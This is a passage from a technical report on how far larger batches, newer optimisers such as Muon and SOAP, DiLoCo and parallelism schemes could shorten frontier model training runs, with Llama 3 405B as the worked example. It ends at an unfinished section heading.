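In the newer experiments, a larger model trained on the same data could use only a slightly larger batch, which conflicts with part of the 2018 explanation. McCandlish and colleagues expected the critical batch size to rise as the loss falls, because the true gradient gets weaker while the noise stays about the same. A larger model reaches a lower loss on the same data, so its critical batch size should have been noticeably larger. Zhang and colleagues argue from theory that once a network is wide enough, making it wider hardly changes how it trains, so the critical batch size should stop changing too. They proved that the critical batch size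 grows with data, but only for linear regression, a much simpler problem.

Frontier models train on far more data than the small models in these experiments, so they should be able to use much larger batches. But the critical batch size grows more slowly than the data, so training on more data still takes more consecutive steps. If the critical batch size grows as data to the power 0.47, the minimum number of steps grows as data to the power 0.53, and ten times as much data needs at least 3.4 times as many steps.

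### Measuring the limit during a run

The experiments above give one limit for a whole run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how that limit changes during training. They continued training from saved checkpoints of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, two earlier open models from the Allen Institute for AI, trying several batch sizes from each checkpoint. They raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a common rule for Adam, the type of optimiser these models use. After 2 billion more tokens, they compared the losses. They defined the critical batch size at each checkpoint as the largest one whose loss was within 0.01 of the loss with every smaller batch.

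In both models the limit was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then flattened at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues judged from measurements on the smaller model that the limit reached half that level by 168 billion tokens of training and the full level by 503 billion. The limit followed a similar path in both models despite their sevenfold difference in size, which agrees with the finding that model size has little effect on the limit.

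It makes sense that the limit starts near zero, because an untrained model has almost everything to learn and can learn the same first lessons, such as which words are common, from nearly any text. Later, what remains to be learned differs from one text to another, so it takes more samples to find an update that helps with all of them. Developers therefore also have a reason to start with a small batch and enlarge it during training, as Meta did with Llama 3.

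The flat part is harder to interpret. The last OLMo 7B checkpoint was at step 477,000, or about 2 trillion tokens at that model's usual batch size, so the measurements cover far more training than the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. If the limit really stays at 16.8 million tokens once it levels off, more data will not allow larger batches, and the power law must eventually fail. But the method may have underestimated the limit. Changing the batch size temporarily disturbs training, and each 2-billion-token test lasted only about 120 steps at a batch size of 16.8 million tokens, or 60 steps at twice that size. Merrill and colleagues accept that a longer test could give higher values. The 0.01 tolerance was also arbitrary.

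They also did complete training runs, which suggest the limit isn't much too low at that size. They trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens with 4.2 million tokens per step, and again with 16.8 million. The larger batch took 75% fewer steps. After a further 50 billion tokens in which the learning rate fell to zero, its loss was 2.5506, compared with 2.5486 for the smaller batch. The fit by Zhang and colleagues puts the 20% limit for this much data at about 6 million tokens. A batch nearly three times that size barely raised the loss, so their fit may set the limit too low for longer runs.

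### Why the noise scale gives a different answer

Measuring the critical batch size by training many models takes a lot of compute, but a developer can estimate the noise scale from a single run. A gradient averaged over *B* samples has an expected squared length of |G|² + tr(Σ) ÷ B. Measuring this length at two batch sizes gives two equations, enough to solve for |G|², the strength of the true gradient, and tr(Σ), the amount of noise. Their ratio, tr(Σ) ÷ |G|², is a simplified noise scale that leaves out the curvature *H*, which would take too much compute to calculate for a large model. McCandlish and colleagues found that this simplified scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude. OpenAI used the noise scale as a guide when training GPT-3.

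For the OLMo models, Merrill and colleagues found that the simplified noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size they measured directly. In the 7B model, the two also changed differently over training. A developer who used the noise scale to set the batch size would have chosen a far smaller batch and taken many more steps than necessary.

The noise scale depends on two assumptions. One is that the optimiser moves the parameters straight along the estimated gradient, whereas Adam rescales each parameter's update using its recent gradients. The other is that the loss curves equally in every direction, which lets *H* drop out of the formula. The simplified ratio can be badly wrong if a few directions with sharp curvature matter most and have relatively little noise, or if most of the noise lies in directions that hardly affect the loss.

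It is unclear which assumption causes most of the error. McCandlish and colleagues also trained some of their networks with Adam and still got reasonable predictions, so the optimiser alone may not explain it. The direct measurements are much better evidence because they test whether a larger batch makes the loss worse, which is what a developer wants to know. The failure of the noise scale doesn't undermine the trade-off curve, which Bergsma and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues fitted to actual training runs without using the noise scale.

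### The scaling laws of 2026

In practice, very small batches also need extra data, but the trade-off curve implies that the smallest possible batch always uses data most efficiently. Two 2026 papers replace the curve with laws in which an intermediate batch size is best. A third, *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026), derives how the batch size should change during a run.

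Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, splits the effect of data on the loss into separate terms for batch size and number of steps:

*loss = constant + a ÷ (parameters)^α + b ÷ (batch size)^β + c ÷ (steps)^γ*

For a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch shrinks the third term but leaves fewer steps, which raises the fourth. The best balance is a batch of about 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, where *D* is the number of training tokens. Model size doesn't affect it. Schaipp fitted the law to 246 results selected from about 3,000 existing runs, and it reproduces the finding by Zhang and colleagues that the critical batch size depends on data and hardly on model size.

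For 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives a best batch size of about 20 million tokens. This size gives the lowest loss from a fixed amount of data, so a developer in a hurry could go beyond it. Schaipp estimates that the batch sizes that waste no more than 5% of the compute span roughly a factor of four, which would be about 10 to 40 million tokens here.

At larger batches, Schaipp's law broadly agrees with the older trade-off curve. Its fitted exponents imply that a batch ten times the best size would reach the same loss with about a fifth of the steps and a little under twice the data. The older curve, with the limit from Zhang and colleagues, gives about 22% of the steps and 2.2 times the data. This agreement is encouraging because the two fits use different runs. However, Schaipp's law predicts the loss poorly at the edges of the tested range, and its fitted constant is close to zero,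 which would mean that a big enough model could predict text perfectly.

In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the critical batch size no longer applies to a common way of training, in which developers keep the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only near the end. They found that the loss curves for different batch sizes cross during the constant phase. Smaller batches needed less data to reach a high loss but more data to reach a low one. They therefore propose a minimum batch size, below which the model never reaches a given loss, and a best batch size, which reaches that loss with the least data. Both rise as the loss falls.

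Their experiments used models of up to 1 billion parameters and the same learning rate for every batch size. The older theory assumes a learning rate tuned to each batch size, so at least some of the crossing may come from a learning rate that was too high for the small batches. Their result also matters little for the shortest possible run, because their replacement formula has the same shape as the old one at the large-batch end, where the data needed rises steeply as the number of steps approaches a minimum.

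### The limit for 15.6 trillion tokens

Whether Meta could have trained Llama 3 405B with batches larger than 16 million tokens depends on how far the measured laws extend.

The formula that Zhang and colleagues give for the 20% limit is

*critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47*

For Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens of data, the formula gives a limit of 53,000 to 55,000 sequences, or **27 to 28 million tokens**, about 1.7 times the batch Meta used. This takes *D* in millions of tokens and the batch size in sequences of 512 tokens, which must be the units if the formula is to match the forecasts Zhang and colleagues list. They forecast a limit of 2,833 for 30 billion tokens. Putting 30,000 into the formula gives about 2,900, which is as close as the rounded exponent allows. The note to their table gives *D* in billions, but putting in 30 gives only 113. Bergsma and colleagues quote the formula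 with both quantities in tokens, which gives 36 million tokens for Llama 3 but doesn't match the forecasts either.

This is a very long extrapolation. No experiment used more than about 24.6 billion tokens, and Llama 3's dataset is some 630 times larger. Over that range, a small error in the exponent changes the result a lot. Starting from the same limit at 24.6 billion tokens, an exponent of 0.40 would give Llama 3 a limit of 17 million tokens, and 0.50 would give 33 million.

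Such fits can be fragile. In Schaipp's work, a direct power-law fit to all the runs in the dataset gives a best batch size of 24 million tokens when extrapolated to 15.6 trillion training tokens. Leaving out the runs with the most data for each model size reduces that to 9 million. An older formula from DeepSeek, as Schaipp converts it, gives about 100 million.

The direct measurements by Merrill and colleagues need much less extrapolation, about a factor of eight in data. Their plateau of 16.8 million tokens is exactly the size of Llama 3's largest batch (2,048 × 8,192 tokens). The match is probably a coincidence, made more likely by the habit of choosing powers of two. If the plateau is real, Meta was already at the point where a larger batch starts to require more data to reach the same loss.

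DeepSeek used batches of about 60 million tokens, more than twice the 20% limit for a similar amount of data. Its run shows that batches this large can produce a good model, but without a matching run at a smaller batch size, we can't tell how much data they wasted. For a run of Llama 3's length, a batch of somewhere between 16 and 40 million tokens seems likely to waste little data. Larger batches should still save time, but they would waste more data as they grow.

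### What this means for the length of a run

The limit from Zhang and colleagues and the trade-off curve together give an estimate of how much time larger batches would save. A 20% limit of 27 million tokens implies a critical batch size, in the older sense, of about 135 million tokens. The table below shows what matching Llama 3 405B's loss would take at different batch sizes. It assumes that the developer uses one batch size throughout the run and adds GPUs in proportion to it, so that every step still takes 5.9 seconds.

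| Batch size | GPUs | Tokens needed | Steps | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 16,384 | 15.6 trillion | 975,000 | 67 days |
| 27 million | 28,000 | 16.7 trillion | 620,000 | 43 days |
| 64 million | 66,000 | 20.6 trillion | 321,000 | 22 days |
| 135 million | 138,000 | 27.9 trillion | 207,000 | 14 days |
| 270 million | 276,000 | 41.8 trillion | 155,000 | 11 days |
| Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 103,000 | 7 days |

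Each doubling of the batch saves less time than the one before, and this pattern holds even though the exact figures depend on the extrapolation. The first few doublings save weeks. Beyond the critical size, another doubling takes 138,000 more GPUs and saves less than four days. With steps of 5.9 seconds, no number of GPUs would bring the run below a week by enlarging the batch alone.

The earlier estimate that Llama 3 405B would take under ten days on Grok 3's cluster assumed that the amount of data stayed the same. If xAI used all of the cluster's extra speed to process larger batches, each batch would contain about 110 million tokens, and the run would need 25 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, which would take about 16 days.

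The developer also needs enough text to supply the extra tokens. A developer with only 15.6 trillion tokens of suitable text would have to repeat some of it to use the larger batches in the table, and the model may learn less from repeated text.

A developer who is free to change the model can also save time by training a smaller one on more data. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that this can be the best choice when both time and compute matter. The smaller model's steps are faster, and the additional data raises the critical batch size, so more accelerators can share each step. A developer repeating an existing recipe doesn't have this option because the model's size is already fixed.

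## Training methods that raise or lower the batch-size limit

The limits in the previous section mostly come from training in which the batch size stays constant, an Adam-type optimiser updates the weights, all accelerators combine their gradients at every step, and the model sees each text once. Changing any of these conditions can change how many consecutive steps a run needs.

### Growing the batch during the run

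The critical batch size rises during training, so the batch can grow with it. With batch-size warmup, the developer starts with a small batch and doubles it each time the critical batch size has doubled.

Merrill and colleagues tried this on OLMo 1B, using the limits they had measured from its checkpoints. They started with 4.2 million tokens per step, raised this to 8.4 million after 168 billion tokens of training and then to 16.8 million after 503 billion, and multiplied the learning rate by √2 each time. They compared this run with the two constant-batch runs described earlier. The step counts below follow from the schedules and include the final 50 billion tokens, when the learning rate fell to zero.

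| Batch size | Steps | Loss after 608 billion tokens | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million throughout | 157,000 | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 4.2 million, growing to 16.8 million | 89,000 | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| 16.8 million throughout | 39,000 | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

The run with warmup took 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run and ended with a slightly lower training loss. The warmup model was slightly better at predicting held-out web text from C4, but slightly worse at predicting text from the Pile (another public collection) and the correct answers to benchmark questions. With only one run of each kind, differences this small don't show that either model is better.

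A developer who wants to finish quickly might prefer to use the large batch from the start. That run took less than half as many steps as the one with warmup, and its final loss was only 0.007 higher. In a longer run, though, the safer start that warmup provides adds proportionally far fewer steps, because the early phase is a smaller share of the whole. With the same schedule, a run on Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 980,000 steps, only 5% more than with 16.8 million tokens per step throughout.

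Warmup helps a developer reach a large batch size without harming the model along the way, but it doesn't raise the level at which the batch-size limit flattens out.

### Optimisers that make better use of large batches

Even with no noise in the gradient, a single step can reduce the loss only by a limited amount, because the loss curves. Suppose the loss slopes equally in two directions but curves 100 times as sharply in one of them. An update along the gradient must be short to avoid overshooting in the sharply curved direction, so it makes almost no progress in the other. An update adjusted for the curvature in each direction would reduce the loss about 25 times as much. This correction, called preconditioning, can lower the minimum number of steps, which increasing the batch size cannot do.

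Adam corrects each parameter separately. But a layer's weights form a matrix, and the directions that matter usually involve many weights at once. Several newer optimisers therefore work on whole matrices:

- Shampoo keeps running statistics on how the rows of the gradient vary together, and likewise the columns, and uses them to rescale the update.
- SOAP uses the same statistics to rotate the gradient into better coordinates, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back.
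- Muon keeps no such statistics. It takes a running average of the gradient, which can be written as a sum of simple patterns of different strengths (the singular value decomposition, *UΣVᵀ*), and makes all the strengths roughly equal (*UVᵀ*). Weak patterns then change the weights as much as strong ones.

Preconditioning amplifies gradients in flat directions, where they tend to be weak, and this also amplifies the noise. Larger batches have less noise to amplify, so the benefit of preconditioning depends on batch size. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) proved for a simplified loss that full curvature correction can do worse than plain gradient descent at small batches and better at large ones, even when both use their best settings.

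#### How much Muon helps

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compares Muon with AdamW, the usual version of Adam, on models of up to 4 billion parameters and batches of up to 16 million tokens. AdamW needed more tokens than Muon to reach the same loss at every batch size, and the ratio of AdamW's tokens to Muon's stayed level or rose as the batch grew. Models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters all needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW to reach a loss of 3.2.

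A constant ratio means that Muon saves the same proportion of steps at large batches as at small ones. That shortens a run, but it doesn't show that Muon raises the critical batch size. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that it does. The paper reports how many steps a 150-million-parameter model needed to reach a fixed loss. The number stopped falling at about 4 million tokens per batch with AdamW, but with Muon and SOAP it kept falling, more and more slowly, up to about 12 million.

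In contrast to some other tests, *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that Muon's advantage on a 320-million-parameter model was clearest at small and moderate batch sizes and narrowed at the largest ones.

NVIDIA ran the largest tests, reported in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026). It trained two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion (8 billion active) on 1 trillion. The larger model reached a lower training loss with Muon and 50 million tokens per step than with AdamW and 25 million, in half the steps for most of the run. On benchmarks, the Muon model averaged higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). NVIDIA also compared Muon with SOAP on another 30-billion-parameter model at up to 100 million tokens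 per step. Training was stable with both, and SOAP did slightly better.

These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the optimiser's effect. The 50-million-token run also used batch-size warmup, which the AdamW run it beat did not. Khona and colleagues also report that AdamW did badly at larger batches, but they set the learning rates by the usual square-root rule instead of retuning them. Dang and colleagues tested that rule for Muon on a small language model. It did worse than keeping the learning rate unchanged once batches reached about 1 million tokens. Badly chosen learning rates may therefore explain some of AdamW's poor results. NVIDIA's two main runs were also small, each using only about 1/700 of the compute of Llama 3 405B.

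Mixture-of-experts models may also tolerate large batches better, independently of the optimiser, because each expert processes only part of the batch. If each token passes through 8 of 256 experts, an expert processes about 3% of the batch on average, or about 2 million tokens in a batch of 60 million. The parameters that every token uses still process the whole batch, so Khona and colleagues expect them to set the limit.

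No optimiser is best at every batch size. Dang and colleagues tuned five optimisers separately at each batch size, on a small model trained on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP did best at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it came third, behind Shampoo and Muon. A developer who picks an optimiser from tests at small batches may therefore pick the wrong one for a short run, which needs large batches.

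The same work suggests that much of the damage from large batches arises in a small number of directions where the loss curves sharply. Dang and colleagues enlarged the batch 16-fold partway through training, which raised the loss compared with a run that kept the small batch. When they repeated the experiment but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 most sharply curved directions, out of about 85 million, the gap shrank by between 35% and 59.5% over the next 8% of training. Doing the same for 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. An optimiser that treated the sharply curved directions differently might therefore support much larger batches, though the experiment covers only the period just after the batch was enlarged.

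#### How few steps might be enough

Abreu and colleagues also looked for the limit on how much curvature information can help training. They used Gauss–Newton, which replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current weights and the loss with a quadratic one, then finds the weights that minimise the result. Unlike Shampoo or Muon, it accounts for how changes in different layers interact.

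In one experiment, each optimiser used batches so large that increasing them further would hardly reduce the number of steps. After a short warmup with AdamW, the 150-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 Gauss–Newton steps. SOAP took 292 steps, and Muon took about 16 times as many as Gauss–Newton. A version of Gauss–Newton that ignored the interactions between layers took 78 steps, so most of the reduction in steps is possible when each layer is treated separately.

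Despite taking only 54 steps, the method was about 1.5 times slower than ordinary training, by Abreu and colleagues' estimate. The Gauss–Newton matrix is far too large to store, so they solved each minimisation with a long series of small inner steps, using Muon on the approximate model. At 240 million tokens per batch and about 131,000 tokens per inner step, each of the 54 steps contained about 1,800 inner steps, run one after another. The 54 steps also used about 13 billion tokens, more than four times the usual amount for a model of that size.

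The experiment shows that training with very large batches can take fewer than the hundreds of steps that SOAP and Muon need. A developer could use this only if they could solve the inner problem in parallel, and nobody has tested whether the gain holds in a model thousands of times larger.

#### What each step costs

Muon adds a series of matrix multiplications to each training step. These take the same amount of work at any batch size, so their share of the arithmetic shrinks as the batch grows. For a square matrix *m* numbers wide and a batch of *B* tokens, each round of multiplications increases the arithmetic for that matrix by a fraction of about *m ÷ B*. Llama 3 405B is 16,384 wide, so with 16 million tokens per step and the 16 rounds that NVIDIA used, the overhead would be between 1% and 2%.

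The extra time can be longer than that suggests, because each matrix must be processed as a whole. The largest matrices in Llama 3 405B measure 16,384 by 53,248. A single GPU running at 400 TFLOP/s would need about 2.6 seconds for 16 rounds on one of them, almost half of Meta's 5.9-second step. A developer would have to split the work on each large matrix among several GPUs, which NVIDIA's software supports, or use fewer rounds.

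SOAP needs much more memory than AdamW because it has to store the row and column statistics at full precision. The standard version saves time by refreshing its coordinates only every ten steps or so, but at large batches this made an 8-billion-parameter model diverge. Khona and colleagues restored stability by recalculating the coordinates at every step with the newest gradient included.

### Synchronising less often

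DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training) lets groups of accelerators work separately for a while instead of combining their gradients at every step. Each group starts with the same weights and takes, say, 30 ordinary steps on its own share of the data. The software then averages the groups' changes to the weights, treats the average as a gradient, and applies it to the shared weights with momentum, meaning that part of each earlier change carries over into the next. All groups continue from the updated weights.

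*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on models from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens per parameter and AdamW for the local steps. The table gives the final loss compared with ordinary training.

| Groups | 35 million parameters | 2.4 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1% | −0.4% | −0.2% |
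| 2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.1% | not tested |

Splitting the accelerators into more groups generally raises the loss, but the penalty shrinks as models grow. For comparison, the researchers' fitted scaling law predicts that making an ordinary model 11% smaller raises its loss by about 1.1%.

DiLoCo also worked best with larger batches. Formulas that Charles and colleagues fitted imply that, at 10 billion parameters, the best total batch is about twice as large with one group as in ordinary training, three times as large with two and four to five times as large with four. Since the amount of data is fixed, the number of consecutive steps falls by the same factor. Adding groups has diminishing returns. In a joint fit over all their runs, doubling the number of groups raises the best batch size by only about 27%.

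A single group has no other groups to synchronise with, so its training differs from ordinary training only in the additional momentum update every 30 steps. It still does better, so this part of the benefit comes from a better optimiser, and a developer with a fast network could get it without splitting the cluster. All the comparisons used AdamW, so it is not known whether the additional update would improve on Muon.

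The savings in communication are much larger. In a simulation of a 405-billion-parameter model spread over several data centres, keeping the accelerators busy half the time required a connection of 126.5 gigabits per second for ordinary training, and 2 gigabits per second if the groups synchronised every 100 steps. This matters most to a developer whose chips are in different places. Charles and colleagues calculated shorter training times even on fast networks, because of the larger batches, but their calculations were idealised and they did not time actual runs. The best batch sizes in their tests were also far below the 16 million tokens that Meta used, so the multipliers may not apply to a frontier run.

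### Repeating the data

The methods described so far reduce the number of steps, but running short of text can increase it. Developers who have used up their best text can train on it again. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026), a study from Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI, found that the best batch size is surprisingly small when text is repeated.

Min trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on a fixed pool of 1 billion tokens of web text. Batch sizes ranged from 16 or 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens up to 512 sequences. For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes through the pool, and recorded the lowest loss on held-out text. All three models did best with about 64 sequences, or 262,000 tokens. Published models of similar size used 512 to 2,048 sequences, and formulas fitted to single-pass training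 give batch sizes three to five times as large as the best one Min found.

Cutting the batch size from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977 for the largest model, from 3.136 to 3.093 for the middle one and from 3.416 to 3.332 for the smallest. When Min repeated runs of the largest model on other samples of text, the results varied by about 0.003 or less.

The likely reason is overfitting, in which a model learns the particular texts in its training pool at the expense of predicting new text. Late in training, the large-batch model had a lower loss on the training text than the model trained with 64 sequences per batch, but a higher loss on new text. Noise in small-batch gradients seems to hinder memorising. With 16 sequences per batch, the model overfitted again because it was updated so many times.

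Min then reduced the overfitting in other ways with an adapted recipe, which cuts the documents into new sequences on every pass, uses the same matrix to embed and predict tokens, and applies weight decay to that matrix. The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with step counts calculated from the number of passes and the batch size.

| Recipe | Batch (sequences) | Best number of passes | Steps | Loss |
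|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 512 | 8 | 3,800 | 3.124 |
| Ordinary | 64 | 20 | 76,000 | 2.977 |
| Adapted | 512 | 28 | 13,000 | 3.030 |
| Adapted | 64 | 32 | 122,000 | 2.946 |

With the ordinary recipe, the best result improves on the best result with batches of 512 sequences, but takes 20 times as many consecutive steps. The adapted recipe achieves almost two thirds of that improvement at the large batch size, in about a sixth of the steps. Min also tried other ways to get the benefits of small-batch noise in large-batch training, including DiLoCo, which improved accuracy on benchmark questions but did not consistently improve the loss on held-out text.

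Min extrapolated the results to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens. The fitted formulas give 214 passes over the data with 1,536 sequences per batch, or 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step, training would take **22.6 years** on 6,144 H100s. Min warns that this is an extreme extrapolation and that the numbers are illustrative. The largest pool in the experiments had 3 billion tokens, less than 1/3,000 as many. The estimate also assumes training until the model has learned almost everything it can from the pool, and a developer with a deadline would stop much earlier. In Min's experiments, the best batch size shrank as the time limit grew.

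For a run like Llama 3's, the effect is probably minor. Even with a batch of 135 million tokens, the run would make fewer than two passes through Meta's data, by the previous section's estimate. Earlier research found that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for about four passes, and Min found that this holds for more passes when batches are larger. Repetition becomes a serious obstacle to a short run only when the pool of data is so small that the run needs many passes.

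### What large runs have adopted

Large models have been trained with both growing batches and the Muon optimizer. Meta increased the batch size while training Llama 3 405B, Kimi trained K2 with a variant of Muon, and Sirovatka and colleagues used Muon for Trinity Large.

AdamW with a constant batch size is still in use. *K2-Horizon* lists one batch size for the whole pretraining of each of its six models, all trained with AdamW. For the largest, the developers first planned 67 million tokens per step, close to DeepSeek-V3's 63 million. They tested scaled-down versions of that batch, and of one half as large, on three small models. The smaller batch cut the training loss by 3% to 5%, but on held-out text it helped only two of the three models, by about 1% or less. They chose 34 million tokens, which doubled the number of steps to 450,000. The small models were dense, meaning that every token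 used all the parameters, so the tests may have understated how large a batch a mixture-of-experts model can tolerate.

None of these developers reports using local updates such as DiLoCo's. K2-Horizon's developers also enlarged their supply of text by generating about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining data.

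## Spreading one training step over more accelerators

If the batch size is fixed, a developer can shorten a run only by finishing each step sooner. A one-week run of Llama 3 405B would need steps of about half a second, compared with 5.9 seconds in Meta's run. The developer can split each step over more GPUs, which leaves each GPU with less arithmetic to do but often nearly as much data to exchange with the others.

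### Four ways to divide the work

Most of the arithmetic in a step consists of matrix multiplications between the numbers that represent the tokens and a layer's weights. Software can divide this work by tokens, by weights within a layer, by layers or by experts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that these are the only ways, because a single multiplication can be split only along its tokens or its weights, and separate multiplications can run at the same time only if they belong to different layers or different experts.

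Data parallelism divides a step's tokens among groups of GPUs. Each group holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own sequences. The replicas exchange results only once per step, when they add up their gradients. They do this with an all-reduce, a network operation that sums the values held on many GPUs and gives each GPU the total. In an efficient all-reduce, every GPU first sums one share of the values and then sends that sum to the others. Each GPU receives about two numbers for each value it holds, however many GPUs take part.

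Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across GPUs. Each GPU multiplies the tokens by its own block of weights, which often produces only partial sums, so the GPUs have to add them together with an all-reduce after every one or two multiplications. Because this happens in every layer, developers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server, where the links are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different set of layers, called a stage. Each stage sends its output to the next, and gradients pass back through the stages in reverse order. This requires little communication between GPUs, but the GPUs sit idle some of the time while they wait for work.

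Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. It puts a layer's experts on different GPUs and sends each token's activations to the GPU that holds its expert. Traffic can be uneven because many GPUs may send tokens to the same expert at once.

Large runs combine several methods, and the number of GPUs is the number of replicas times the stages in each replica times the GPUs sharing each layer. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, which used 64 replicas of 8 stages, with 8 GPUs sharing each layer, or 4,096 GPUs in total. Meta trained Llama 3 405B with 128 replicas of 16 stages, also with 8 GPUs sharing each layer.

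### Idle time in a pipeline

The last stage of a pipeline has nothing to do until the first tokens reach it, and the first stage has to wait for gradients to come back. To keep more stages busy, the software cuts each replica's share of the batch into smaller pieces, called microbatches, and sends them through one after another. With *P* stages and *m* microbatches,

*idle share = (P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m)*

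Suppose there are four stages and each takes one second per microbatch. One microbatch takes four seconds to pass through all the stages, and each stage works for only one of those seconds, so it is idle 75% of the time. Four microbatches take seven seconds, and each stage works for four of those seconds, so the idle share falls to 43%. With twelve microbatches, it is 20%.

Adding replicas at a fixed batch size leaves fewer microbatches for each pipeline, so the idle share rises. When Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs, each replica had 16 pipeline stages and processed 16 sequences per step. If each sequence is one microbatch, the simple formula gives an idle share of 48%.

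Meta avoided most of this idle time by interleaving, in which each GPU holds several separate groups of layers and every microbatch goes through the pipeline several times. With *i* rounds, the idle share becomes (P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + i × m). Meta's description of its layout implies eight rounds, with one layer per GPU in each, which reduces the idle share to 10.5% but requires about eight times as much traffic between stages.

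A newer schedule removes all the idle time by postponing the weight gradients, which no other stage needs, and calculating them in the gaps. It requires at least 2P − 1 microbatches and about twice as much memory as interleaving.

### How much data has to move

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph compare the methods by how many numbers the GPUs must receive in total during one step. The right-hand column shows what their formulas give for Meta's layout.

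| Method | Numbers received per step | Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 × parameters × (replicas − 1) | 103 trillion |
| Tensor | 8 × tokens × layers × √(model width × inner width × GPUs per layer) | 925 trillion |
| Pipeline | 2 × tokens × model width × (stages × rounds − 1) | 67 trillion |
| Expert | 2 × tokens × model width × (layers − 1) × (groups − 1) ÷ groups | none |

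The inner width is the larger dimension of a layer's weight matrices. In Llama 3 405B it is 53,248, and the model width is 16,384. The tensor formula assumes many GPUs per layer and matrices cut in both directions. With only eight GPUs, cutting in one direction requires less communication, so the Llama figure uses the formula for that case: 4 × tokens × layers × model width × (GPUs per layer − 1). The real figure is roughly twice as high, because Llama's attention and its other matrices run one after the other and each requires its own all-reduce.

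Splitting each layer over just eight GPUs therefore creates about nine times as much traffic as synchronizing 128 replicas. Data and pipeline traffic rise in proportion to the number of replicas and stages, respectively. Tensor traffic rises only with the square root of the number of GPUs per layer once that number is large, and expert traffic hardly rises after the first few groups. For a large enough cluster, increasing all the divisions together minimizes traffic. With sixteen times as many GPUs, a developer would use twice as many replicas, twice as many stages and four times as many GPUs per layer.

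Traffic slows training only if GPUs have to wait for it. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), data-parallel traffic is large but causes little waiting, because it can travel while the GPUs are still calculating. GPUs often have to wait for all of the tensor-parallel traffic, because the next multiplication needs the result. Meta's engineers reduced the wait by sending the data in pieces and starting to multiply as soon as the first piece arrived. In a test on one server, this made the tensor-parallel work 1.57 times as fast. Their new communication software as a whole shortened the training steps of Llama 4, Llama 3's successor, by up to 12%.

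### Why utilisation falls

Suppose Meta had kept adding replicas at the same batch size. Each GPU would still hold about 3.2 billion parameters, so it would still receive about 6.3 billion numbers per step to combine gradients and update the weights. This takes 0.25 seconds at the H100 network speed that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, 25 billion numbers per second per GPU. That is 4% of a 5.9-second step and can easily overlap with the arithmetic. On 131,072 GPUs, the arithmetic would take only 0.74 seconds at the same speed per GPU, but the communication would still take 0.25 seconds.

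Tensor parallelism has a milder form of the same problem. Spreading a layer over four times as many GPUs cuts each GPU's arithmetic to a quarter, but its traffic only to a half.

This happens because smaller matrix multiplications involve more data relative to their arithmetic. Multiplying two square matrices of width *d* takes about 2*d*³ FLOP but involves only about 3*d*² numbers. Halving the width cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the amount of data per FLOP doubles.

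This also applies inside a single GPU, which has to fetch weights from its main memory before using them. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte. With 8-bit numbers, it needs square matrices about 900 wide to keep its arithmetic units busy. If the matrices are much smaller, those units sit idle while they wait for data from memory.

Communication takes even longer in practice because real networks rarely deliver their full speed for small or distant transfers. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) found that operations such as all-reduce needed messages larger than about 256 megabytes to use the full bandwidth. When traffic crossed between more sections of the network, bandwidth fell by up to 17% for these operations and by up to 70% for messages between two GPUs. *An Engineering Journey Training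 Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), the developers' account of training the Swiss open model Apertus on up to 4,096 GPUs, reports many small messages in the phases with the most communication. It concludes that communication and system integration limit training at large scale more than peak arithmetic speed does.

Adding GPUs to a cluster that has reached its bandwidth limit can still make each training step faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation then falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. By the cube-root rule, eight times as many GPUs would run at half the utilisation, so they would finish the step four times as fast but use twice as many GPU-hours.

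### The largest cluster that keeps its GPUs busy

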